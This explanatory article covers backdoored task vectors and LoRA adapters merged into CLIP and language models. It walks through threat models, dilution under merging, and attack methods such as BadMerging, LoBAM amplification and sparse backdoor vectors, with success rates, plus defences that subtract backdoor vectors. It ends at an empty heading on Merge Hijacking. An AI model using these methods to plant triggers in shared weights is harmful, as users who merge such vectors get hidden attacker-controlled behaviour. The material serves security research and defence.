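# Backdoors in third-party task vectors added to language models

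## What a task vector is and what a backdoor is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Several companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download such a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of one task, such as answering medical questions. Fine-tuning produces a second set of the same number of weights, mostly close to the originals. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, which lists how far fine-tuning moved each weight.

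Task vectors are useful because a person who wants the medical ability can add somebody else's task vector to their own copy of the model without training it. But the fine-tuner may also have trained in a second behaviour. If that behaviour stays hidden until the input contains a word or phrase that the fine-tuner chose, it is a backdoor, and anyone who adds the vector also adds the backdoor.

### Arithmetic on weights

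Adding and subtracting task vectors goes by the name of task arithmetic. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from the Chinese technology company Tencent, credit the idea to Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Write θ_pre for the weights of the base model and θ_t for the weights after fine-tuning on a task t. The task vector is then

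τ = θ_t − θ_pre,

with the subtraction done weight by weight. Before adding τ to a model, the user multiplies it by a number λ, the scaling factor.

Here is the whole procedure for an imaginary model with four weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, θ_pre | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned model, θ_t | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Task vector, τ | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
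| Adding with λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Subtracting with λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With λ = 1, adding the task vector gives exactly the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.5, every weight moves half the distance, and with λ = 2 it moves twice the distance (weight 1 would end at 0.90). Moving the weights halfway may not give the model half the new ability, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. According to Song and Zheng, a large λ makes the model better at the new task but can damage its general abilities, while a small λ protects those abilities but leaves the model worse at the new task. No formula gives the right λ in advance, so a sensible user tries a few values on test questions and keeps the best one.

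Developers can add a task vector to teach a model a task or subtract one to remove it. To make a model less toxic, for instance, a developer can fine-tune a copy on toxic text, compute the task vector and subtract it from the original model's weights. Song and Zheng note that too large a scaling factor λ also harms abilities the developer wanted to keep.

The remaining use is analogy, which combines three vectors: θ_pre + τ_a + τ_b − τ_c. Suppose a team wants to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative but has labels only for film reviews. It fine-tunes one model on the labelled film reviews (τ_a), one on plain restaurant text (τ_b) and one on plain film text (τ_c). The difference τ_b − τ_c roughly represents the change from films to restaurants, so adding it to τ_a should adapt the review classifier to restaurants. The same arithmetic is used with word vectors, where king minus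 man plus woman gives queen. Each vector can have its own λ.

"Task vector" also has a second meaning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) borrows the term for an activation, a temporary internal state that forms while a model reads worked examples in its prompt. This state does not change the model's weights and is unrelated to the vectors that people download and add to models.

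### Merging several vectors

Most users want more than one extra ability. Merging means combining several task vectors with one base model, without further training, and in its simplest form it is just a longer sum:

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

All the task vectors in a merge need the same architecture and the same base model. If two networks start from different random weights, weight number 1,000 in one has no particular relation to weight number 1,000 in the other, and averaging the networks usually produces one that works badly. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so fine-tuned copies of a single base model tend to stay inside one "loss basin", a region of possible weights where the error remains low, and the points between the copies lie in that region too. An attacker's vector can therefore only reach people who use the base model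 it came from.

Even with a shared base, vectors get in each other's way. Take a second task vector for the imaginary model, (0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00), and merge it with the first at λ = 0.5 each. The merged weights are 0.65, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.85. Look at weight 3. The first vector asked for a change of −0.20, the second for +0.10, and after scaling the merged model has moved by −0.05, a quarter of what the first task wanted. Song and Zheng call this a sign conflict, and they list two popular methods that try to limit such damage:

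- TIES-Merging sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero, takes a vote on the sign for every weight, and averages only the changes that agree with the winning sign. For weight 3 it would throw away the +0.10 and keep the −0.20 (still to be multiplied by λ).
- DARE deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected total the same. If it deletes 90% of the changes, each survivor grows tenfold.

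Free toolkits such as MergeKit let people without expertise use these merging methods, and merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. The variety of methods complicates an attack, because each method changes a downloaded vector differently before the vector takes effect, and the attacker cannot know which one a user will run.

### LoRA adapters

A task vector for a model with seven billion weights has seven billion entries, so it is as awkward to store and send as the model itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the base model and trained two thin matrices, B and A, next to each weight matrix they wanted to change. For an original matrix W₀ and input x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. BA has the same shape as W₀, but B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r (the rank) is small.

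A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with r = 8 hold 65,536 in total. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using r = 4 and changing only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers.

The small file with B and A in it is a LoRA adapter, and it is a task vector in compact form. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) spells out the equality for a single layer:

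ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_pre-trained = (α/r)BA,

where α is a constant fixed before training. Multiply the two matrices, apply the constant, and the result is exactly the block of τ that belongs to that layer. For layers without an adapter, the block is all zeros. Everything about scaling, adding and subtracting carries over. Hu and colleagues themselves describe folding BA into the weights and later subtracting it again to recover W₀.

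Merging works the same way, layer by layer. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) defines a direct merge as the sum of all the adapters' scaled updates, with λ = 1 for each by default. The sum has to be over the products BA. Adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that neither adapter was trained to produce. Similarly, halving both B and A shrinks the update to a quarter rather than half.

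Adapters merge less well than full task vectors. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) attributes this to weaker alignment among models trained with LoRA than among fully fine-tuned ones. So evidence that a backdoor survives a merge of full task vectors does not show that it would survive a merge of adapters, or vice versa.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

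*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski et al., 2023) illustrates a backdoor with a model that classifies text by sentiment. The model classifies ordinary text correctly, but if the text contains the word "Instance", it answers "negative" even if the review is positive. "Instance" is the trigger, and "negative" is the attacker's target.

An attacker can plant such a backdoor without special access to the network's internals. The attacker collects correctly labeled reviews, copies some of them, inserts the trigger into the copies, relabels the copies as negative, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. Training pushes the model to fit all the examples, and the easiest way to fit the doctored ones is to learn that the trigger means "negative". The share of doctored examples is called the poisoning rate. If 200 of 1,000 training reviews carry the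 trigger and the false label, the poisoning rate is 20%. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same rate in its attack on merged language models.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate describe the result. If the model labels 460 of 500 ordinary test reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. If the tester then inserts the trigger into 250 positive reviews and the model labels 240 of them negative, the attack success rate is 96%. The tester uses positive reviews because the model would label a negative review negative anyway, so it wouldn't show whether the trigger works. Kandpal and colleagues leave out such inputs for this reason.

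Neither figure means much without a comparison. A perfectly honest model might misread 20 of those 250 positive reviews, which would give it an "attack success rate" of 8% with no backdoor present. Likewise, a clean accuracy of 92% is good camouflage if a clean model trained on the same task reaches 92%, and poor camouflage if the clean model reaches 98%. (Comparing the weights of such a pair, one backdoored and one clean, is also how researchers isolate the backdoor itself, as a difference called the backdoor vector.)

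The user can measure clean accuracy before installing anything. The attack success rate is out of reach, because measuring it requires the trigger.

A user can give a language model the same task in many different wordings, so Kandpal and colleagues required the backdoor to work under any reasonable prompt. They also required the model to keep its skill at unrelated tasks. They wrote twelve prompts for sentiment classification that differed from the one used in the poisoning, and tried them on three backdoored language models. In the largest, GPT-J with six billion weights, the attack success rate was above 90% on all twelve. The smaller models were more sensitive to the wording. The attacker supplied complete fine-tuned models, so the experiment did not test vectors that a user scales and mixes.

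Models that write free text have no fixed set of labels for an attacker to target, so Yuan and colleagues used the same fixed string of text as the target for every task. The attack succeeds when an input containing the trigger makes the model produce that string.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what the attacker can do, and what counts as success. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed threat model for task vectors. The paper develops it mainly on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text labels, and also runs the attack on language models such as Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B.

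Their setting is a hosting site like Hugging Face or ModelScope, which they compare to an app store for abilities. The comparison is slightly premature, because these sites usually offer base models and fine-tuned models rather than task vectors. The user downloads both and subtracts the base model from the fine-tuned one. A LoRA adapter is already the difference, so it needs no subtraction. The attacker therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone to install an unfamiliar kind of file. The attacker uploads what looks like another fine-tuned Llama, and the user turns it into a backdoored task vector, which carries both the advertised ability and the backdoor.

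The attacker knows every weight of the base model, because it is public, and fully controls how one published model is trained. After the download, the user privately chooses the scaling factor λ, whether to add or subtract the vector, and which other vectors go into the same model. Yuan and colleagues, who studied only language models, make nearly the same assumptions. Their attacker contributes a single upload and does not know how many other models the user will merge, what tasks those models perform, or which merging method and settings the user will choose. Neither attacker tampers with the user's computer or training data. The harm comes from the values of the weights, unlike an attack that hides malicious code in a model file to run on the user's machine.

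The attacker needs the upload to perform well on its advertised task, or nobody will keep it. Hsu and colleagues assume that the attacker checks this and discards any backdoored model whose accuracy is too low. Yuan and colleagues set a stricter standard, because a careful user tests both the upload and the merged model. The upload should match a clean model on its own task, and the merged model should match a clean merge on every task in it.

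The attacker also needs the trigger to work in the user's final model, which the attacker has never seen. This is the hard part, because a conventional backdoor only has to work in the weights the attacker trained, but here nobody may ever run those weights unchanged. If the change of −0.20 in weight 3 in the earlier example had been part of a backdoor, merging the two imaginary vectors would have left only −0.05 of it. Scaling by λ removed half of the original change, and an opposing change from a clean vector cancelled another quarter. This weakening is called dilution. If the user had subtracted the vector instead, the sign of the change would have been reversed.

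Hsu and colleagues want a single backdoored vector to work under addition, subtraction and analogy, while Yuan and colleagues require only that it still work after merging. An attack that meets the broader requirement is more impressive, but attackers may not need to meet it. Someone who downloads a vector to gain an ability would most naturally add it to their model, and Song and Zheng call addition the most widely used operation. An attacker who ignored users who subtract vectors would still reach most of the users worth targeting.

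Both threat models also assume that the user picks the attacker's upload from many similar ones, and that the trigger later appears in the model's input. How easily an attacker can insert the trigger depends on the application. Anyone can put a chosen word in a product review, but it is much harder to get that word into the input of a model that reads only a company's internal documents.

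## How a backdoor is stored in a difference of weights

A backdoored model learns its advertised task and its backdoor in the same round of fine-tuning, and nothing in the finished weights marks which lesson caused which change. To pull the two apart, researchers train a clean twin: a second model that starts from the same base model and learns the same task, but without the poisoned examples. Write θ_clean for the twin's weights and θ_bd for the backdoored model's weights. The backdoored task vector is θ_bd − θ_pre. Adding θ_clean and taking it away again changes nothing, so

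θ_bd − θ_pre = (θ_clean − θ_pre) + (θ_bd − θ_clean).

The first bracket is the task vector that an honest fine-tuner would have published, τ_clean. The other bracket is the backdoor vector, which can go by the letter β. In short,

τ_bd = τ_clean + β.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating β itself as a task vector, which one can scale, add, subtract and compare with others. The example below does this for the imaginary model with four weights, using the earlier task vector as τ_clean and an invented β.

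| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task vector, τ_clean | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Backdoor vector, β | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Backdoored task vector, τ_bd | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Base model plus τ_bd, λ = 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.125 | −0.02 | 0.84 |

The user downloads only τ_bd, so they can't tell that the change of 0.15 in weight 2 comes entirely from the backdoor, while most of the 0.22 in weight 1 comes from the clean task. Infinitely many other pairs of τ_clean and β would give the same sums. Scaling the vector doesn't separate the two parts either. Since λτ_bd = λτ_clean + λβ, any λ that adds half of the ability's weight changes also adds half of the backdoor's. In a merge, λβ is one more term in the sum, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes its backdoored merged model this way.

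β is not a pure sample of the backdoor, though. Two clean models that differ only in the random seed of their training also end up with slightly different weights, so θ_bd − θ_clean contains some of this ordinary variation, and a different twin gives a different β.

The equation holds for any three sets of weights, so by itself it is not evidence about behaviour. Testing is needed to show whether adding β to a clean model introduces the backdoor and changes little else.

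### Adding the backdoor vector to a clean model

Pawlak and colleagues tested this on image classifiers built from CLIP. They fine-tuned only the image encoder and used a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, about 1% of the picture, as the trigger. As they added λβ to the clean twin with increasing λ, the attack success rate rose steeply and accuracy on ordinary images stayed level.

Accuracy was expected to be high at both ends of that curve, because λ = 0 gives the clean twin and λ = 1 gives the backdoored model, which the attacker had trained to be accurate. The experiment also shows no dip in between, although one was possible. The steepness probably arises because a classifier outputs whichever label scores highest, so a triggered image keeps its correct label until the target's score overtakes it. Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the target 4, and the full β adds 8 to the target. If the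 target's score grows in proportion to λ, the label is still correct at λ = 0.5 and flips just past λ = 0.75. If many images flip at similar values of λ, a small increase in λ flips most of them at once. Halving λ may therefore remove nearly all of the backdoor or hardly any of it, depending on whether the new λ is below or above most of those values.

Subtracting all of β from the backdoored model leaves the clean twin, by definition, but anyone who can compute β already has the twin and could use it instead. Pawlak and colleagues trained their own backdoor, with a plain white square as its trigger, and subtracted its vector from merges that contained somebody else's backdoor. In a merge of one backdoored and nine clean CLIP models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet100 (a set of photographs in 100 categories), this cut the other backdoor's success rate from 84% to 51% and lowered clean accuracy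 by 0.7 points. This is surprising, and it suggests that the two backdoors have something in common.

### Injected and inherent triggers

Part of what they have in common may be the base model. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has no special effect on the base model and works only because the backdoored model was trained to respond to it. Their example is BadNets, a standard attack from 2017. An inherent trigger is a pattern that the attacker optimises until it misleads the base model, before any poisoning. The attacker then fine-tunes a model to respond to the pattern more strongly. *BadMerging* (2024) introduced the best-known attack of this kind on merged models, which uses a patch computed to push any image towards the target class.

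Such weaknesses are common in models nobody has attacked. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, scanned 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors. An attacker can search the public base model for them.

With an inherent trigger, a high attack success rate does not show that a backdoored vector was merged. Pawlak and colleagues merged clean CLIP models and tested the results on images containing triggers. Injected triggers had no effect, but inherent triggers still worked. Their effect weakened as more models were merged if the models had all learned the same task, but stayed strong if they had learned different tasks.

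In a merge of six CLIP models with different tasks, one of them a backdoored CIFAR100 classifier (small pictures in 100 categories), BadMerging succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images and BadNets on 2%. This difference doesn't measure how much tougher the backdoor in the BadMerging vector is, because the attack would have succeeded on some of those images even if the user had never downloaded the attacker's vector, and their share can't be determined from the 99.9% figure alone.

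A control experiment separates the effect of the backdoored task vector from that of the base model. The tester builds the merge twice with the same clean vectors and scaling factors, once with the backdoored vector and once with its clean twin, and tests both merges on the same images with the same trigger. If the attack succeeds on 90% of the images with the backdoored vector and on 70% with the twin, the backdoored vector accounts for 20 points and the base model for the rest. When the clean merge already reaches 95%, the difference cannot exceed 5 points however strong β is, so it makes more sense to count only the images on which the trigger fails in the clean merge. The all-clean merges of Pawlak and colleagues provide the baseline, but they do not subtract it from the success rates in their tables.

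An inherent trigger is in one way worse for the user than an injected one, because refusing the third-party vector does not remove the weakness. How well such a trigger works depends heavily on the base model. In merges of ten models with the same task, BadMerging succeeded on 27% of triggered CIFAR100 images and 84% of ImageNet100 images with the smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/32, but on only 0.1% and 0.3% with the larger ViT-L/14. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the trigger's size explains the difference. ViT-B/32 cuts a picture into tiles 32 pixels wide, so a 22-pixel patch in the corner fits inside one tile, but ViT-L/14 uses 14-pixel tiles, so the patch spreads over several. They did not test this explanation by changing the patch to fit the smaller tiles.

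### Similarity and transfer between backdoors

If inherent triggers exploit the same weaknesses of the same base model, their backdoor vectors should be similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposites, regardless of their scale. In the four-weight example, τ_clean and β have a cosine similarity of about 0.21.

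Pawlak and colleagues report these averages for CLIP:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors, same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors (inherent) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors (injected) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One BadMerging, one BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

They conclude that inherent triggers share a general structure, since their vectors are more alike than even the task vectors of models trained for the same task. The ranking fits that idea. A model has less to learn when fine-tuning strengthens an existing weakness than when it must build a response from nothing, so separate runs may well make similar changes.

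The absolute values are more doubtful. If the random deviations X, Y and Z of three training runs are equally long and unrelated, the differences X − Z and Y − Z still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain −Z. Backdoor vectors are differences of this kind, so two of them computed with the same clean twin, or from the same backdoored model, would have a similarity near 0.5 even without a common backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues do not state how they formed their pairs. If they used the same method for both attacks, the gap between BadMerging and BadNets is still informative, but a value of 0.50 or 0.57 in the mixed row may mean very little.

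Transfer is a more direct sign that two backdoors are related. It is the change in how often one backdoor's trigger works after adding another backdoor's vector to the model. On ViT-B/32, Pawlak and colleagues found strong positive transfer between backdoors that differed only in the random seed or the position of the patch. Transfer was weaker between backdoors with different target classes or different tasks.

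Transfer between backdoors also depends on direction. Adding a small amount of a BadNets vector raised the success of BadMerging, but a BadMerging vector did not do the same for BadNets. Likewise, the vector for a smaller trigger helped a larger trigger much more than the larger trigger's vector helped the smaller one. Cosine similarity cannot explain these differences, since it is the same in both directions. For the two attacks, a plausible reason is that BadMerging's inherent trigger already moves the base model partway toward the wrong answer, so an imprecise change to the weights is enough, while BadNets' injected trigger needs the specific response that its own training created.

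Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found that subtracting a backdoor direction estimated on one dataset can weaken a backdoor trained on another, again in CLIP. They estimated the direction by fine-tuning a backdoored model a little further on 2,000 triggered images and taking the resulting change in weights, rather than by training a clean twin. They made an estimate on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and subtracted it from a backdoored model trained on SUN397, a set of scenes. The two models shared a patch trigger but had different target labels. The attack success rate on SUN397 fell from 91% to 1%, and clean accuracy fell from 75% to 69%. With a faint noise pattern as the trigger, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 5%, but accuracy dropped by 12 points. So the estimate captured much of the learned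 tendency to ignore the picture when the trigger appears, independently of the dataset and the label, but it also included some weight changes that the model needed to classify ordinary images.

Both attackers and defenders can use the structure that backdoor vectors share. Pawlak and colleagues combine several backdoor vectors into a stronger "sparse backdoor vector", and their white-square subtraction defence relies on the same overlap.

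### When changes in weights add up

All of this arithmetic assumes that when two weight changes add, their effects on behaviour roughly add too. For a small enough change, calculus gives a reason. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x, and let g be its gradient at the base model, which lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Then

f(x; θ_pre + τ_clean + β) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + g·τ_clean + g·β,

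and the honest part and the backdoor each make their own contribution. The approximation ignores curvature, meaning that g itself changes as the weights move. A one-weight model with output w² shows how the error grows. At w = 1, increases of 0.1 and 0.2 change the output by 0.21 and 0.44 separately, which adds up to 0.65, and by 0.69 together. With increases of 1 and 2 the separate effects add up to 11 and the joint effect is 15. The changes are ten times larger and the error, 4 instead of 0.04, is a hundred times larger.

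Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for averaging two fine-tuned models. The merged model takes a share α of one model's weights and 1 − α of the other's. Its output differs from the same weighted average of the two models' outputs by at most α(1 − α)Cd²/2, where d is the distance between the models and C is an upper limit on the curvature between them. The bound is largest when the shares are equal. A shared base model keeps d small.

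Fine-tuning changes CLIP too much for a straight-line approximation to be accurate. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) added the same eight task vectors to the network and to its straight-line approximation at the base weights. The real ViT-B/32 averaged 71.4% accuracy over the eight tasks, while the approximation averaged 57.1%. The formula above therefore does not fully explain why task arithmetic works in CLIP.

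They instead propose a weaker condition called weight disentanglement, which requires each task vector to change the model's output only on inputs from its own task. The vector's effect on those inputs can be arbitrarily nonlinear. For a backdoor, the two sets of inputs are ordinary inputs and triggered inputs. The level accuracy curve of Pawlak and colleagues is what one would see if β changed the output only on triggered inputs.

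Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the condition directly. They scaled their estimated backdoor direction until subtracting it brought the attack success rate to zero, and treated the rest of the backdoored task vector as the clean part. On ordinary images, a model with both parts mostly made the same predictions as a model with only the clean part. On triggered images, it mostly made the same predictions as a model with only the backdoor part. Some separation was inevitable because they chose the scale by its effect on the attack, but the procedure did not guarantee the agreement they found over a broad range of scaling factors for both parts.

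Zhu and colleagues got a less clear result when they used Pawlak and colleagues' method to subtract a stand-in backdoor vector from a merge of six CLIP models with different tasks. Average clean accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 63.6% to 42.9%, and the attack still succeeded 64% of the time. They attribute this to weights that serve both the backdoor and the legitimate tasks. That may be right, but a stand-in that poorly matched the actual backdoor vector would also reduce accuracy without removing much of the backdoor. The single-task merge lost only 0.7 points, so a good result in one kind of merge does not guarantee a good result in another.

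Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pairs of CLIP task vectors interfered little near the base model but more and more once both scaling factors exceeded 1. They found no disentanglement in networks with random weights, so it seems to come from pre-training. A user who amplifies a downloaded vector may get a backdoor that is stronger, weaker or mixed up with the legitimate task, and cannot tell which from the decomposition.

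Pawlak and colleagues state that their results cover CLIP-like image models and that the question remains open for language models. Hsu and colleagues also ran their attack on language models, but this does not establish that the backdoor occupies a separable part of the vector. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) called the inner workings of backdoors in fine-tuned language models a "black box" when introducing their study, *Backdoor Attribution*.

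The closest evidence suggests some entanglement between the backdoor and the model's other behavior. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares a language model's average activations on triggered and ordinary inputs, and treats the difference as the direction of the backdoor. Simply removing that direction from the weights also damaged the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the two overlapped. This direction is in the model's temporary activations and is not the vector β, so the result doesn't contradict the CLIP findings. But it gives a reason to doubt that those findings apply unchanged to language models, and an image classifier could not have shown the damage to refusals.

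Backdoors made by editing weights directly could be easier to isolate. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes an earlier attack that reprograms a few dormant neurons in a language-model agent, without a poisoned training set. Subtracting the unedited weights from the edited ones gives exactly the backdoor, with no variation between training runs. A downloaded task vector would more typically contain a fine-tuned backdoor. The direct test for that kind is to repeat the CLIP experiment on a language model by training a clean and a backdoored copy, adding β to the clean one in steps, and recording the attack success rate, task accuracy and refusal rate at each step.

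## Whether a backdoor survives merging with other vectors

Suppose a user merges ten task vectors for the same task and multiplies each by 0.1. Nine are clean, and one is τ₁ + β, a clean part plus a backdoor vector. The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_pre + 0.1(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₁₀) + 0.1β.

The ten vectors in the bracket mostly change the weights in similar directions, so adding a tenth of each gives a result fairly close to one whole vector. β occurs only once, so a tenth of it remains. Merging therefore dilutes the backdoor much more than the ability.

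Pawlak and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.56 between clean CLIP vectors for CIFAR100, which gives a rough idea of the difference. If ten such vectors are equally long, their average extends (1 + 9 × 0.56)/10, or about 60%, of the way along any one of them. The merge therefore keeps about 60% of each fine-tuner's changes and 10% of the backdoor's, assuming that the clean vectors are orthogonal to β.

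This advantage disappears when the vectors come from different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues found that the similarity between such vectors is close to zero. If only one of the ten vectors teaches medicine, none of the others reinforces it, and λ shrinks the weight changes for medicine exactly as much as those for the backdoor. A user who wants the merged model to be useful for medicine has to keep λ fairly high, which also preserves more of the backdoor.

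A tenth of β may still be enough to change the label, because some backdoors need only a small part of it. In a same-task merge, though, the nine clean vectors also push the model toward the correct label.

### One backdoored vector among ten

Pawlak and colleagues ran this experiment with ten CLIP models, all fine-tuned on the same task, using the ViT-B/32 image encoder and λ = 0.1. The attack success rates are averages over five target classes:

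| Attack | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Sparse backdoor vector built from BadNets | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Sparse backdoor vector built from BadMerging | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.1 points of the all-clean merge in every case, so a user testing the merged model would not have noticed anything.

Dilution effectively destroyed the BadNets backdoor. Its success rate of 0.2% is no higher than one would expect from ordinary misclassification among a hundred categories. BadMerging did much better, although part of its success comes from its inherent trigger. Its result on CIFAR100 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

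The merging method also affects the backdoor's success rate, but not in a consistent direction. When Pawlak and colleagues replaced the plain sum with TIES-Merging, BadMerging's success rate rose to 58% on CIFAR100 and fell to 67% on ImageNet100. BadNets stayed below 1% on both.

### Training for an unknown merge

BadMerging counters dilution by preparing the backdoor during training for a range of merge strengths. Yuan and colleagues describe its method as an optimised trigger combined with a loss based on feature interpolation. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. Blending features in different proportions imitates weaker and stronger merges, and training on the blends favours a backdoor that works even when little of β is left.

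The method works well when the attacker fine-tunes all of the model's weights. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder in a merge of six CLIP models trained for different tasks, and it succeeded on 98.6% of triggered images. It almost never worked on the same encoder when Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models trained for a single task. The two experiments differ in the number of models, the mixture of tasks and possibly the details of the trigger, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the merge.

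BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.6% to 57.3% when Yin and colleagues trained the malicious model with rank-8 LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. They suspect that LoRA changes the weights too little. The fully fine-tuned malicious model's task vector had a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 129, compared with only 5.3 for the LoRA version. If a merge also contains fully fine-tuned clean models, their much larger changes can easily outweigh such a small vector.

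### Amplifying the backdoor part

LoBAM makes up for this by enlarging β before the upload. The attacker trains a backdoored model and a clean one, both with LoRA, and publishes

θ_upload = θ_clean + kβ,

where k is an amplification factor greater than 1. After the user multiplies the task vector by λ, the model contains λkβ. With λ = 0.1 and k = 5, half of the original β is left instead of a tenth. The clean part of the vector keeps its normal size, so in principle the upload should still perform its advertised task.

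Yin and colleagues tested the LoBAM attack on three combinations of six image tasks. When LoBAM targeted the task the attacker had trained on, it succeeded on 96% to 99.9% of triggered images under plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES-Merging. The BadNets attack stayed below 2% under the same conditions. LoBAM succeeded less often with AdaMerging, at 74% to 86%. AdaMerging learns a separate scaling factor for each vector and may have given the attacker's vector a smaller one, but Yin and colleagues do not report the factors.

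The number of merged models had only a modest effect. LoBAM succeeded at least 99% of the time with two models and 92% to 99% of the time with eight, depending on the tasks. One would expect this if k is large enough that merging can shrink kβ considerably and still leave enough of it to change the label.

Yin and colleagues argue that amplifying β alone is essential. Their evidence is that the attack success rate fell below 1% when they multiplied the whole malicious model by a constant greater than 2. This comparison is unfair because it also scales the base model's weights, and doubling every weight in a network usually ruins its performance, with or without a backdoor. A better test would have scaled only the malicious task vector, comparing k(τ_clean + β) with τ_clean + kβ.

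A more serious gap in the LoBAM experiments is that the main results include attack success rates but not accuracy on ordinary images. Amplification can reduce this accuracy, because multiplying β by k also multiplies the accidental differences between the two training runs and any changes that interfere with the advertised task. When Yuan and colleagues tried LoBAM on language models, they found a large loss of accuracy.

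### Keeping the weights that agree

A sparse backdoor vector is an attempt to amplify the backdoor without amplifying the accidents. Pawlak and colleagues compute several backdoor vectors for the same attack, add them together, and set to zero every weight on which the vectors disagree about the sign. Here is the procedure with three invented vectors for a model with four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
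|---|---|---|---|---|
| First backdoor vector | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Second backdoor vector | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Third backdoor vector | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Sum | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Sparse backdoor vector | 0 | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0 |

Training noise should push a weight up in some runs and down in others, so it tends to fail the sign test. A change that the backdoor needs should have the same sign in every run. In the example, the method removes weights 1 and 4 and keeps weights 2 and 3.

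The method cleans the backdoor and also amplifies it, because it adds the vectors instead of averaging them. The surviving entries are therefore much larger than in any single vector. Weight 2, for example, grows from about 0.14 to 0.41. After multiplication by 0.1, it contributes 0.041 to the merged model, roughly three times what one ordinary backdoor vector would contribute.

The results fit that explanation. As Pawlak and colleagues increased the number of BadMerging vectors from one to five, success on CIFAR100 in the ten-model merge rose from 27% to 55%, 80%, 92% and then 97%. The effect of merge size also fits. If five vectors agree closely, their sum is about 5β, so a merge at λ = 0.1 leaves about half of β and one at λ = 0.2 leaves all of it. Sparse vectors built from BadNets reached only 12% and 29% in the ten-model merges at λ = 0.1, but 100% in six-model merges at λ = 0.2, where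 the backdoor would be back to about full strength. This held whether the six models had learned the same task or different ones.

Pawlak and colleagues attribute the gain to agreement between signs. In a control, they kept the same number of weights, chosen at random, and BadMerging reached only 36% on CIFAR100 instead of 97%. The control shows that the choice of weights matters, but the random selection also produced a shorter vector, because weights with matching signs add up while the others partly cancel. Rescaling both vectors to the same length would have shown how much of the gain comes from choosing better weights and how much from having a longer vector.

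The threshold also depends on the network, so a user can't assume that a vector added at one tenth strength is safe. Sparse BadNets vectors succeeded 12% and 29% of the time in the ten-model merge on ViT-B/32, but at least 99.5% of the time in the same merge on ConvNeXt, another image encoder for CLIP.

### Merge Hijacking on language models

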